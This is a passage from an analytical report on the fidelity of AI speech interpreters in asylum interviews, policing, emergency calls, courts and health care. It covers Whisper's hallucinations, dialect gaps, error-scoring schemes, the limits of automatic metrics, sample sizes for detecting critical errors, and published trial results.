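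Most of the evidence on hallucination concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released openly in 2022. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions, and about 38% of those cases contained potentially harmful or misleading statements (summarised in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, 2026). The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses. Such pauses are a symptom of aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech, so the failure affects some speakers more than others (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026). An interviewee who stops repeatedly while describing torture produces similar audio, but the 2024 study did not include interviews about torture.

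Whisper outputs text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the pieces before it as well as on the audio. When the audio contains no speech, Whisper can still produce text from patterns it learned in training. In 2025 Barański and colleagues, whose results *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* also reports, gave a large version of Whisper recordings without any speech and got text back for 40.3% of them. The invented text often consisted of subtitle phrases, fillers or repeated acknowledgements. An officer would probably ignore a subtitle phrase because it would look absurd in the middle of an interview, but a "yes" or "okay" transcribed from silence is much worse because it looks like an answer to the last question.

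Whisper still invents sentences in 2026. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested it on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other non-speech sounds, and found that invented sentences were neither rare nor confined to difficult audio. Developers have also trained other recognisers on Whisper's output, so other products may have the same fault. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it ran. On their non-speech recordings, this cut the large model's hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

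The starting rate of 86.88% is more than double the figure from 2025, which suggests that these rates depend heavily on the recordings tested. Neither rate can be used to predict how often Whisper would output words nobody said in an interview, where people speak most of the time. A system can also discard silent stretches before recognition, or delete from the transcript any phrase on a list of known hallucinations. Discarding silence seems safer, because if the list included "okay", the system could delete a real answer.

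### Dialects, low-resource languages and mixed speech

Many asylum applicants speak a low-resource language, meaning a language or dialect with little recorded or written data for training a system. *MGhana-ST* (2026) describes a translation system for four Ghanaian languages (Ga, Twi, Ewe and Fante) trained on 12.78 hours of speech, of which only 1.62 hours were Fante. Its developers did not compare it with a chained system because they knew of no recogniser that handled any of them with acceptable accuracy. For such languages, the choice may be between a direct model, which produces no transcript, and no AI interpreter.

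*NaijaS2ST* (2026), which introduces a set of test recordings for Nigerian languages, identifies a shortage of matched speech that covers several accents and translation in both directions. Adding recordings of one standard accent would only partly address this shortage. Interviews need translation in both directions because an applicant can answer accurately only if the question is translated accurately.

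A supplier's list of supported languages can hide these gaps. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, examined a machine translation service for text messages to an American emergency centre. The supplier advertised 55 languages, but for Arabic the service supported only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It accepted Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while the area's Nepali speakers, mostly from a Bhutanese community, almost always text in Latin letters. The script problem does not affect speech, but the Arabic problem does, because few people would describe a beating in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news broadcasts.

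Papi and colleagues measured how dialect affects the performance of speech systems, using recordings of people who read the same passages in Standard Mandarin and in their own regional dialect. When the speakers changed to dialect, quality scores fell by 32% to 49% for chained systems and by about a fifth for two of the best speech-capable language models. A system that performs well on "Chinese" may therefore be unsuitable for a particular Chinese speaker.

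*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that in most of the world people mix languages within a single utterance. An interviewee might use an official language for "court" or "warrant" and their home language for everything else. If the system has fixed on one language, the recogniser may turn a word from the other into a similar-sounding word in the first. In Papi and colleagues' tests of mixed speech, chains built on Whisper and one speech-capable language model did best, but the speech mixed English with other well-resourced languages.

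For uncommon language pairs, such as Dari and Italian, a developer may have too little paired text to train a direct translator. The system may then translate through English, and distinctions that English lacks can disappear. An Italian officer who asks "Siete andati?" is asking whether a group went. English uses "Did you go?" for one person or several, so the question may reach the interviewee in the singular. She may truthfully answer no because she stayed behind while her brothers went. Even a model that translates directly may favour meanings that English marks if it was trained mainly on English text.

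### Names, calendars and pronouns

In the invented interview, the month Asad was mistaken for a person, and real asylum papers have contained the reverse mistake. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report from September 2023, described machine translations that turned names into months, gave wrong time frames and mixed up pronouns. Ariel Koren, founder of the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, said one of its translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on.

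The report also followed a Brazilian man under the pseudonym Carlos. He could not read or write, so in immigration detention he completed his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet app that translated his words. The form that reached the court had the wrong city and state, and some sentences were reversed. His later translator believed that these mistakes led the authorities to refuse his first requests for release. He was released in May 2020. Her belief is not proof, the 40% is one person's estimate, and Koren's organisation provides human translation. The tools are also several years old, but systems can still make these specific kinds of error.

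Names are difficult because a recogniser favours probable words, and the name of an unfamiliar village is improbable. Papi and colleagues tested names from European Parliament speeches, many of them well known, and most of the chains reproduced only about two-thirds exactly. Some of the rest were probably harmless spelling differences, but an official comparing documents can mistake one village spelled two ways for two villages.

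The system can get a date wrong at any step. *Pānzdah* (fifteen) and *shānzdah* (sixteen) differ mainly in their first consonant, so speech recognition can confuse them. Translation may keep the foreign month, replace it with "August" or convert the whole date. An officer who sees "6 August" cannot tell whether the interviewee or the system converted it.

Dari has one pronoun, *u*, for both "he" and "she". English usually requires a choice, so if the speaker has not made the person's sex clear, a system has to guess or use "they". In "The doctor said *u* would report me", it could translate *u* as "he" because its training text contained more male doctors. Papi and colleagues found a similar tendency in translation from English into languages with grammatical gender. Many systems did worse when a person's occupation ran against gender stereotype, even though the sentence gave the person's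 gender. A guess about an unknown doctor may be harmless, but in an account of sexual violence or a same-sex relationship it could change the claim. The interviewer's next question would then repeat the wrong assumption, and the interviewee would not hear the error because "he" and "she" both become *u* in Dari.

### Noise and distress

Interview rooms have background noise from typing, rustling paper and other people's voices. In Papi and colleagues' tests, background voices cut every system's quality score by more than a third. Inspecting the output, the researchers found that the speech recognisers in chained systems often hallucinated under noise. The translating language models had no access to the audio, and they passed on the invented material or elaborated on it. Most speech-capable language models lost less quality, but the loss was still large.

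Distress affects how people speak. People who are crying breathe in the middle of words, lower their voices and leave sentences unfinished. Little research tests how systems perform with real crying, but Harrington reports a 30% error rate for one speaker whose only apparent difficulty was a mumbling voice. The rate could plausibly be higher for a speaker who whispers through tears.

Self-corrections can also make a translation worse. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (Züfle, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 stretches of English telephone conversation and their translation into eight languages. Adding "um" and similar fillers to a clean transcript had no measurable effect on translation quality, but false starts and self-corrections lowered an automatic quality score by about three to four points. If an interviewee says "on the fifteenth, no, the sixteenth", a system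 that tidies the sentence may keep the wrong date or hide that she changed it.

The chain strips out the speaker's manner of speaking in stages. Turn detection can cut a long hesitation away from the sentence it belongs to. Speech recognition keeps the words and, at best, some of the fillers, but discards stress and the shaking of a voice. *Human vs. Machine Interpreting Today* (2024), from the American Translators Association (ATA), gives the example of "I don't want to sing that song for Mary", whose meaning depends on which word the speaker emphasises. A translator cannot recover that difference from plain text. Speech synthesis then adds its own intonation, so a terrified answer may sound composed. The Lowy Institute's claim that AI cannot detect distress, confusion or hesitation is too sweeping for systems that process audio directly, but even a system that receives these signals may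 not convey them to the officer.

Züfle and colleagues found that when systems failed to carry over a hesitation or false start, they usually deleted it. Annotators marked 1,098 deletions, against 446 cases in which the translation contained an extra or different disfluency. Direct models, speech-capable language models and chains all showed this pattern. Papi and colleagues found that chains translated emotional speech more accurately than most other systems. But their score measured the quality of the translated text, so losing every trace of the emotion would not have lowered it. Also, the speakers in their recordings were actors or people reading in a particular style.

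Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, asked whether translated speech conveyed what the speaker was trying to do, beyond the literal words. The best competing system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale.

Züfle and colleagues had people rate the emotions in the original audio, in a transcript that kept the speaker's hesitations and in a transcript without them. Readers rated fear and sadness as more intense in the cleaned transcript than in the hesitant one, by 0.21 and 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Raters also agreed more often about whether the speaker's feelings were positive, negative or neutral when they read the cleaned transcript (67.3% of the time) than when they used the audio or the hesitant transcript (about 60.5%). An officer reading a clean rendition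 may therefore feel surer of what an interviewee felt while having less evidence for it.

Telling a system to preserve hesitations does not reliably fix this. When Züfle and colleagues added such an instruction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved in every language they tested, but Llama, Meta's openly available language model, lost up to 17.3 points in some languages on a score of overlap with human translations.

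## How fidelity is measured

Most published scores for speech translation are averages that software calculates over hundreds or thousands of sentences. A public body considering an AI interpreter needs to know how often the system makes critical errors, which an average can conceal. The most direct way to find out is to have people who know both languages compare the system's renditions with the original speech.

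### Scoring by people

Scorers first match each piece of the original to the corresponding piece of the rendition. Single words make poor units for this, even within one language. *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling* (Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, 2017) gives the example of an English subtitle that omits only fillers such as "you know" and "I mean". A word-by-word comparison scores it as 52% accurate, although viewers lose nothing that matters. The paper's own scheme, the NTR model, uses idea units, which usually have about seven words, with one verb phrase and a single run of intonation.

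The scorers then classify each difference. In NTR, omissions, substitutions and additions are content errors, while form errors cover grammar, terminology and style, including register. NTR has no separate class for certainty, so dropping "I think" counts as an omission, and changing "could not" to "did not" counts as a substitution. A public body should record certainty errors separately, because officers judge accounts partly by how sure the speaker sounds.

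NTR also separates translation errors (T) from recognition errors (R), where software transcribes speech incorrectly. The model was designed for live subtitlers who speak their translation into a speech recogniser. In a chained AI interpreter, recognition comes before translation, but developers can still use the distinction to identify which part to repair.

A minor error costs 0.25 points and leaves some of the content intact. A major error costs 0.5 and deprives the listener of an idea unit. A critical error costs 1, and NTR defines it as a new meaning that makes sense in the context, so the listener has no reason to doubt it. The accuracy rate is:

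Accuracy = (N − T − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the rendition, and T and R are the penalty totals. In the following invented exchange, an officer questions a shopkeeper. Both versions are in English for simplicity.

| Original | Rendition | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the soldiers come to your shop, and what did they want? | The same | None | 0 |
| I think it was in March. | It was in March. | Omission (certainty), minor | 0.25 |
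| They wanted my brother. | They wanted my brother. | None | 0 |
| I did not tell them where he was. | I told them where he was. | Substitution, critical | 1 |
| One of them called me a filthy dog. | One of them called me a bad man. | Style (register), minor | 0.25 |
| He hit me with his rifle. | Nothing | Omission, major | 0.5 |
| Then they left. | Then they left. | None | 0 |

The penalties add up to 2 and the renditions contain 38 words, so the accuracy is (38 − 2) ÷ 38 × 100, or 94.7%. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker set 98% as the minimum for acceptable subtitles, so this exchange fails. But if these 38 words were part of a 3,800-word interview, about half an hour of talk, and the rest were flawless, the accuracy would be 99.95%, even though the record would still show the man betraying his brother and omit that a soldier struck him.

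Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker show the same effect in their own worked example, Spanish subtitles for a film scene. The subtitles pass with 98.76% despite a critical error about who left. The researchers insist that the scorer's overall assessment, not the percentage, represents the quality.

The severity levels also need adapting for interviews. NTR rates a missing sentence as less serious than a false one, on the reasoning that viewers who miss a whole recipe cannot get the wrong recipe. But an officer can decide a claim wrongly because of an omission, so leaving out the rifle blow should count as a critical error. Even leaving out "I think" could become critical if the shopkeeper later says April, because the officer would see a contradiction where the shopkeeper had expressed doubt.

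Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, has a severity scale under which the same punctuation error may be critical in one text and insignificant in another. But the scale penalises a repeated error only once per text. That would be a mistake when assessing an AI interpreter that regularly turns "could not" into "did not", since each instance may distort a different fact.

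### Weights, thresholds and disagreement

Translators of written text often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which has seven broad error categories and steeper penalties. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the default penalties as 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The shopkeeper's exchange would receive 32 penalty points. The scorer divides the total by the number of words, usually those in the original, and subtracts the result from 1.

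Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client for legal translation might accept five points per thousand words. At that tolerance, a 3,800-word interview with 32 points would fail. A 6,400-word interview, which lasts about fifty minutes, would pass with the same 32 points if it had no other errors, even though it included the false statement about the brother.

Changing the weights shifts this limit but does not remove it. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses penalties of 1, 5 and 10, so one critical error counts as much as ten minor ones, compared with four in NTR. An organisation can also weight a whole category. In a worked example in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), two major errors in a double-weighted category carry a penalty of 20 points instead of 10. A public body could weight certainty this way, but a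 long enough interview would still dilute the penalty.

A better safeguard is to fail any rendition that contains a critical error, as Lommel and colleagues say many evaluation systems do. The World Health Organization applied a similar rule when it tested AI interpreting, treating a single risk to its reputation as disqualifying. For an AI interpreter that will handle thousands of interviews, the number of critical errors per turn is the useful result, and testers should report it separately from any overall score.

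Scorers do not always agree. In *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, *Journal of Specialised Translation*, July 2026), two trained evaluators applied NTR to speeches interpreted from English into Polish. On a sample of 100 sentences, their agreement on errors was 0.86, where 1 means that both marked exactly the same ones. They then met an experienced interpreter to settle their differences. Style seems harder to judge than accuracy. In *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), a study of written Korean translation, the correlation between annotators was 0.54 for accuracy and 0.34 for style.

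Lommel and colleagues regard disagreement about single sentences as inherent in language and conclude that only larger samples can produce meaningful scores. This is a problem for official interviews, where one sentence may decide a claim. But their argument concerns numerical quality scores, and scorers who cannot agree whether a sentence deserves 85 or 90 should find it easier to agree that "not" is missing.

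Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, object that a difference between the original speech and the interpretation may be an error in one setting and good interpreting in another. They cite two studies of church interpreters who added linking words. One study treated the additions as an aid to comprehension, and the other counted them as errors. There is less to dispute in official interviews, because codes such as the Home Office's forbid additions. But the code doesn't settle how serious a particular change is. To judge that, scorers need to know what decision depends on the interview.

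### Automatic metrics

Scoring by people is slow and expensive. *XQ-MEval* (2026) calls expert annotation with MQM inherently inefficient and costly, and NTR requires similar expertise. Software can score thousands of sentences in minutes, and conventional metrics give the same result each time. According to Downie and Moorkens, American defence researchers created the early metrics to avoid the cost, delay and subjectivity of human scoring. They wanted developers to find out quickly whether a change had improved a system, and metrics are still useful for this.

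BLEU compares short runs of words in a translation with a human reference translation and lowers the score of very short output. TER estimates how much editing the output would need to match the reference. Both depend heavily on wording. *AI, technology and the spoken word* (Braun and Singureanu, 2026) uses the example sentence "The witness said the suspect was seen leaving at 22:45". A French translation that gives the time as 20:45 shares nearly all its words with the reference and would probably get a fairly high BLEU score, while a correct paraphrase may get a lower one.

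COMET is a neural model trained on human ratings of translations. It compares a translation with the original, and usually also with a reference translation, to predict the rating a person would give. It therefore penalizes paraphrase less than metrics that count matching words. A successor, xCOMET, also marks where it detects errors. Some versions need no reference, so developers can show users a quality estimate during a conversation.

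Braun and Singureanu compared such metrics with human NTR scoring in English–Romanian mock trials. The AI interpreter translated "You may read it" into the Romanian for "Maybe you read it", changing a permission into a guess, yet COMET gave the passage 92 out of 100. It also translated "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" as "When did you wake up?", which still scored 76. A defendant who heard only the Romanian question would have no reason to mention what the officer said or did.

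The metrics were better at comparing whole conditions than at scoring individual sentences. In Braun and Singureanu's human scoring, accuracy was 93.6% for simultaneous interpreting into Romanian, 91.1% for consecutive interpreting into Romanian and 87.6% for consecutive interpreting into English. COMET's averages ranked the three conditions in the same order, at 80.7, 69.1 and 63.0. A metric can therefore help a buyer rule out a poor system, but it can still give a high score to a sentence that misleads a court.

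Developers have mostly validated these metrics on written translation, where each sentence stands alone and a translator has prepared a reference. Interpreters rephrase, reorder and condense, and Korybski and colleagues report that BLEU results vary considerably depending on whether the reference is a translation or an interpretation. Even for written text, *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* found only weak correlations (0.15 to 0.20) between BLEU and human scores.

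Dialogue adds a problem that better reference translations would not solve. If an AI interpreter simplifies a question about seeking protection from the authorities to one about asking the police for help, a metric may score the result as a close paraphrase. The applicant's "No" then gets a perfect score as a translation of "No", even though the applicant was answering a different question from the one the officer asked. The usual metrics are also based on text, so they do not detect an interruption in the wrong place.

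Some research does support using metrics on interpreting. Korybski and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found correlations between metrics and human ratings. One covered consecutive interpreting, and its researchers called for replication before any large study. The other relied on a single interpreter's performance. Downie and Moorkens add that metric scores tend to match human scores more closely when the human raters follow a highly structured rubric. They take this as a sign that human scoring has become more mechanical, although a structured rubric may also simply reduce careless variation.

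They conclude that automatic metrics are not viable measures of interpreting quality on their own. This seems right for official interviews, and the problem may grow as systems improve. *CHORUS* (2026) warns that scores without explicit error analysis can mislead, especially when strong systems differ only subtly. A system that makes few errors can have an excellent average score even if those errors are critical.

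### Language models as scorers

A developer can also ask a language model to mark errors as a person would. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) calls GEMBA-MQM one of the most widely adopted methods. In it, the model receives three worked examples and then identifies errors from which software can calculate an MQM score. Unlike a COMET score alone, the marked errors give a reviewer something to check.

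Korybski and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o with their human evaluators on 40 interpreted speeches. Early trials went well, but when they gave the model one speech after another, it detected between 0% and 85% of the omissions that the humans had marked. The averages for three speeches ranged from 35% to 48%. The model produced less output as the task went on. When an interpreter replaced a reference to type 2 diabetes with a vague remark about being in a risk group, the model's output described the health risk as correctly stated.

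A version of ChatGPT customised with detailed instructions and examples did worse. It skipped some of the speaker's sentences and invented others. In repeated tests, it found at most 28% of the errors that the humans had marked.

The tests, done in 2025, used five-minute speeches on subjects such as hobbies and wellness, so the results do not directly predict performance on interviews. A newer model may also do much better. ChatGPT found some errors that both humans had missed, which is a good reason to use a language model as an additional check. It should not be the only check, particularly if the AI interpreter uses the same model, because both may misunderstand the same expression in the same way.

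### Why averages mislead

A low rate of critical errors per turn can still mean a substantial risk over a whole interview. Suppose an AI interpreter makes a critical error in 0.1% of turns, and errors in different turns are independent. The chance that a 300-turn interview has no critical errors is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one is about 26%.

| Critical errors per turn | Chance of at least one in 100 turns | Chance of at least one in 300 turns |
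|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% |

An authority that holds 10,000 such interviews a year could expect about 3,000 critical errors, in about 2,600 of the interviews. To bring the risk of a critical error in a 300-turn interview below 1%, the system would have to make fewer than one such error in about 30,000 turns. The chance of a wrong decision is lower than the chance of a critical error, because some errors would be noticed during the interview and others would not affect the decision.

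It also assumes that errors occur at random, which they probably don't. Imagine that 95% of interviewees speak a variety that the system handles without critical errors, while the other 5% speak a dialect in which it makes a critical error in 2% of turns. The overall rate is still 0.1%. But now only about 5% of interviews contain a critical error, and nearly every interview in the dialect has at least one, with an average of six. The authority could report the same overall rate in both situations, although in the second the system is unusable for speakers of the dialect.

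### How many turns a test needs

If a test finds no critical errors, the tester can calculate how high the true error rate might still be. With a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting through 3,000 independent turns without a critical error is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. A test of that length with no critical errors therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of turns tested.

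If a test of 300 turns, about the length of one interview, finds no critical errors, it supports only a claim that the critical error rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a 300-turn interview would have a 95% chance of containing at least one critical error. Finding one error in the test raises the number of turns needed to claim a rate below 0.1% to about 4,750 in total.

These numbers are much larger than the samples that translators normally use to measure average quality. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier work recommending more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, for a stable rating. If 0.1% of turns contained a critical error, a sample of 200 turns would contain none about 82% of the time.

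Ten interviews of 300 turns each would supply 3,000 turns, but those turns would not be independent. If the system handles a speaker's accent well in the first ten turns, it will probably do so in the next ten, so each further turn adds less information than a turn from a new speaker. Topics have a similar effect, since a system may correctly interpret hundreds of questions about family and travel but fail whenever someone describes a court summons. Lommel and colleagues also point out that errors in text are not independent or evenly spread, and that one error can trigger another.

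Survey statisticians allow for such clustering by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns taken from each interview and ρ measures how alike turns from the same interview are. A ρ of 0 means they are no more alike than turns from different interviews. If ρ is 0.01, which is low, using all 300 turns from each interview gives a multiplier of about 4, so the test needs roughly 12,000 turns from 40 people. Using 30 turns from each interview reduces the multiplier to 1.29, and the test needs only 3,870 turns from 129 people. Testers would have to estimate ρ from their own data, but recruiting more speakers usually makes better use of scorers' time than scoring more speech from each one.

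### A sound test for one language pair

Each language pair needs its own test, because results for Dari and English are little guide to fidelity between Tigrinya and English. The best test material is recordings of real interviews from closed cases, which an authority could use if the interviewees consented and the audio stayed on secure systems. Real interviews contain interruptions, abandoned sentences and answers that people find very hard to give. Braun and Singureanu included features of natural speech in their mock trials, but scripted speech can only approximate real interviews.

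In a test, the system should receive continuous audio and find each speaker's turns itself. Downie and Moorkens cite a 2024 paper by Papi and others on tests that use recordings already cut into segments. Such tests leave it unclear how laboratory results relate to performance in use.

Recordings can't fully test an AI interpreter, because the recorded interviewee is answering questions as the original interpreter worded them, and nobody in the recording can react to the AI. Testers also need live mock interviews, in which people give unscripted accounts, to see whether the AI asks for repeats, points out ambiguities and avoids overreach.

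The test must cover both directions and report them separately. In Braun and Singureanu's consecutive mock-trial material, the error rate was 8.9 weighted points per 100 words into Romanian and 12.4 into English. In an English court, witnesses' and defendants' answers would be interpreted into English, the direction with the higher error rate. Dialects also need separate results. To claim a rate below 0.1% for each of five dialects in each direction, an authority needs ten samples of at least 3,000 turns each, before any allowance for clustering. Few authorities will be able to afford this, and one that tests less should state the weaker limit its sample supports.

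At least two bilingual scorers with no stake in the result should compare every rendition with the audio, without relying on an automatic transcript, because Harrington found that reading a wrong word makes people likely to hear it. They should score written versions of the human and AI renditions without knowing which is which, and judge the voices separately. The scorers can establish what changed but may not know which facts decide an asylum claim or a prosecution, so experienced caseworkers or lawyers should help set the severity levels before the test begins.

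Simple percentage agreement between scorers is almost useless for rare errors. If one turn in a thousand contains a critical error, two scorers who never mark anything will agree on every turn while missing every error. Testers should instead report how many of one scorer's marked errors the other also marked before the two discussed them, as Korybski and colleagues did.

The test also needs a way to estimate how many errors both scorers miss. *XQ-MEval* describes using AI to insert known errors into correct translations to test automatic metrics. Testers could plant lost negations and changed dates among the renditions in the same way. If the scorers catch only 90% of the planted errors, a clean result must cover about 3,300 turns instead of 3,000 to support the same conclusion.

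Several qualified human interpreters should interpret the same material under the same conditions, since any one of them may be unusually good or bad. Braun and Singureanu compared their AI interpreter's accuracy, 87.6% to 93.6%, with about 98% for professional conference interpreters. The human figure came from another study with different speeches, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In live tests, both the interpreters and the AI system must be allowed to ask for clarification, because this is one of the main ways human interpreters avoid errors.

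Developers can change a model at any time, and an update that improves the average score may introduce a new critical error. The authority should therefore repeat the test after each update, including some recordings that the supplier has never received and so cannot train on. To reduce the scoring work, it can run the old and new versions on the same audio and have people score only the renditions that differ. It should run each version several times, because some systems give different output for the same recording. The contract must require the supplier to announce updates or keep the approved version available. Otherwise, the authority cannot know whether its results still apply to the system in use.

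## Where AI interpreters are in use and what tests have found

Border agencies, police forces and emergency call centres use AI translation to talk to the public, but published accounts of this use contain almost no accuracy figures. Most of the useful measurements come from health care, where researchers have given an AI system and human interpreters the same speech and compared the results.

### Asylum and border authorities

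In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament dated 18 November, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2025) said that the department did not use AI or automation for interpreting or translation. He said it was exploring what such tools could do for the migration and borders system, and consulting experts and academics. Norris promised that faster asylum decisions would not reduce accuracy, but he did not say how accurate a translation tool would have to be.

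The department had already encouraged applicants to use such tools themselves. In 2023, it sent some of them a questionnaire of more than 50 questions to complete in English, and recommended "online translation tools" to anyone who found this difficult (Wang, 2025, *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*). An authority can therefore depend on machine translation even when only applicants use it.

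Staff may also use tools that their employer has never adopted. Wang cites a 2024 survey in which at least 33% of 2,520 UK public service professionals had used machine translation at work. Most used openly available tools in a web browser, and 72% said workplace training had never mentioned the subject. The survey covered machine translation in general, so it does not show how many people used it in live conversation. Wang describes one such use, by a doctor who relied on Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to tell the family of two-year-old Awaab Ishak to take him to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. The boy died, and the coroner found that the family should have received clear instructions through an appropriate translator.

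US Customs and Border Protection has its own app, CBP Translate, which runs on Google's translation service. It transcribes what the officer and the traveller say, displays the translation and can play it aloud in some languages. Officers may not use it to take sworn statements or to decide on law enforcement action, and travellers can ask for a human translator. Travellers see a notice that promises "proficient communication" and does not mention mistranslation. Officers may switch to a telephone interpreter if they believe the app is wrong, but an officer who doesn't speak the traveller's language can seldom tell.

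### Police body cameras

In June 2026, police in Stockton, California, were equipping more than 300 officers with body cameras that translate conversations. According to Hoodline's *Stockton Cops Strap On AI Talkback Cams That Speak 50 Languages* (2026), a local news report produced with AI assistance, the officer holds down a button and the camera plays a translation within seconds. The camera either detects the language or uses one that the officer has set. The button marks where a turn begins and ends, which should keep the software from cutting people off when they pause. It also lets the officer decide which of a person's words the camera translates.

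The manufacturer, Axon, says the camera system keeps the translations and a transcript with the video. It also warns that prosecutors should not use a translation as evidence unless a certified human interpreter has verified it. This warning helps a defendant at trial more than a person on the street, because an officer may search or arrest someone because of a translation long before an interpreter hears the recording.

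Hoodline gives no accuracy figures. In A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* (2025), the police chief of Old Westbury, New York, calls his department's camera translation "almost flawless". Reaching a telephone interpreter used to take a few minutes, or longer if officers could not identify the language, so he is well placed to judge the tool's speed. He is less able to judge its accuracy, because nobody could personally check translations from more than 50 languages.

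Little is public about which AI tools UK police forces use. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 2025, forces had published only two records under the government's transparency standard for algorithmic tools, which they are not required to follow. The researchers also held a workshop for 30 police officers, community representatives and academics, where five groups rated the risk of using AI to transcribe or translate victims' calls, statements and interviews. One group rated the risk low, three medium and one unacceptable. Participants were more willing to accept this use for recordings that would not become evidence than for court evidence or emergency calls. They also doubted that it would save time if someone had to check everything. The workshop gathered opinions about a proposed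 use and did not test a system.

### Emergency calls

Convey911, an American company, launched an AI interpreter for telephone emergency calls on 29 June 2026. Its announcement, *ConveyConnect Launches AI Interpreter Built for 911 and Emergency Communications* (2026), says the interpreter supports 26 languages and connects instantly, and that call takers can transfer to a human interpreter with one touch. The announcement gives no error rate, although the company's chief executive says there is "no margin for error" in emergency services.

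Convey911 recommends the AI for routine, predictable calls and human interpreters for high-stakes or emotional ones. This distinction may be hard to apply, because call takers cannot tell which kind of call it is until it has been interpreted. If a caller describes a stabbing and the AI translates it as a minor accident, the call taker will have no reason to transfer the call to a human interpreter.

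The text message service in Ohio that Court and colleagues examined had a similar lack of evidence. Its supplier had given the emergency centre's staff no evaluation data. Its stated aim was to speed up responses to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did. No human translator checked the messages, live or afterwards. The service did not tell people texting the centre that software was translating their words, or show them which language it had detected. Voice calls still went to human interpreters, who handled about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024. The researchers suggest that an emergency line may be the wrong place to pilot automatic translation.

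South Korea is planning a larger system for its 112 police line. UA.News' *South Korea to develop AI translation for 112 emergency service*, which relays a Korea Herald report, says the system will identify the caller's language and translate the conversation with a Korean-speaking operator. It will cover English, Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. The line received 10,348 foreign-language calls in 2024, 21,252 in 2025 and 21,012 in the first eight months of 2026, but has in-house interpreters only for English and Chinese.

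The police plan to finish development by the end of 2027 and modernise the 112 system over the following two years. They estimate the total cost at 45.6 billion won (about $35 million). UA.News reports no accuracy target or test results, but says experts advise having people check the translations.

The plan concerns calls, and Korean police still rely on civilian interpreters for interrogations. But officers already use phone apps and translation devices to tell people why they are being detained and that they have the right to a lawyer. A mistranslation at that point could deprive someone of legal advice before an interpreter arrives.

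### Courts

Orange County Superior Court in California has published accuracy figures, but only for written documents. The court built its own translation tool on Microsoft's software and trained it on court terminology (Runyon, 2025, *AI in court translation*). Certified translators scored each output and found 80% of the Spanish translations usable without changes, while 17% needed minor corrections and 3% contained major errors. For Vietnamese, the figures were 57%, 39% and 4%.

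Translations in the two languages differed greatly in how much minor correction they needed, but hardly at all in major errors. The share of usable translations alone would therefore exaggerate how much riskier Vietnamese was. The court started with low-risk material such as educational texts and video scripts, and a human reviewed every translation. In a live interview, there is no comparable chance to correct a translation before anyone acts on it.

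For speech in a legal setting, the nearest evidence is still Braun and Singureanu's scripted mock trials.

### Comparative trials in health care

Much of the earlier research on spoken translation in clinics measured user satisfaction rather than accuracy. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), which did check the translations, cites a case in which health professionals reported achieving their goal in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%.

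Researchers took 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of real appointments and kept the "um"s and unfinished sentences. In early 2026, an investigator read each passage aloud into Google Translate's voice mode, which translated it into six languages. Qualified medical interpreters, who had completed four-week courses but were not nationally certified, interpreted the original recordings. Professional translators then translated every version back into English without seeing the original. The researchers compared the results with what the doctors had said, and a clinician who did not know which versions came from the app judged whether the discrepancies mattered medically.

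| Language | Google Translate: clinically wrong | Interpreters: clinically wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

One translation changed a doctor's words "every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "If you don't have a headache every morning", which made a daily instruction conditional. Another replaced "sciatica" with "cyst".

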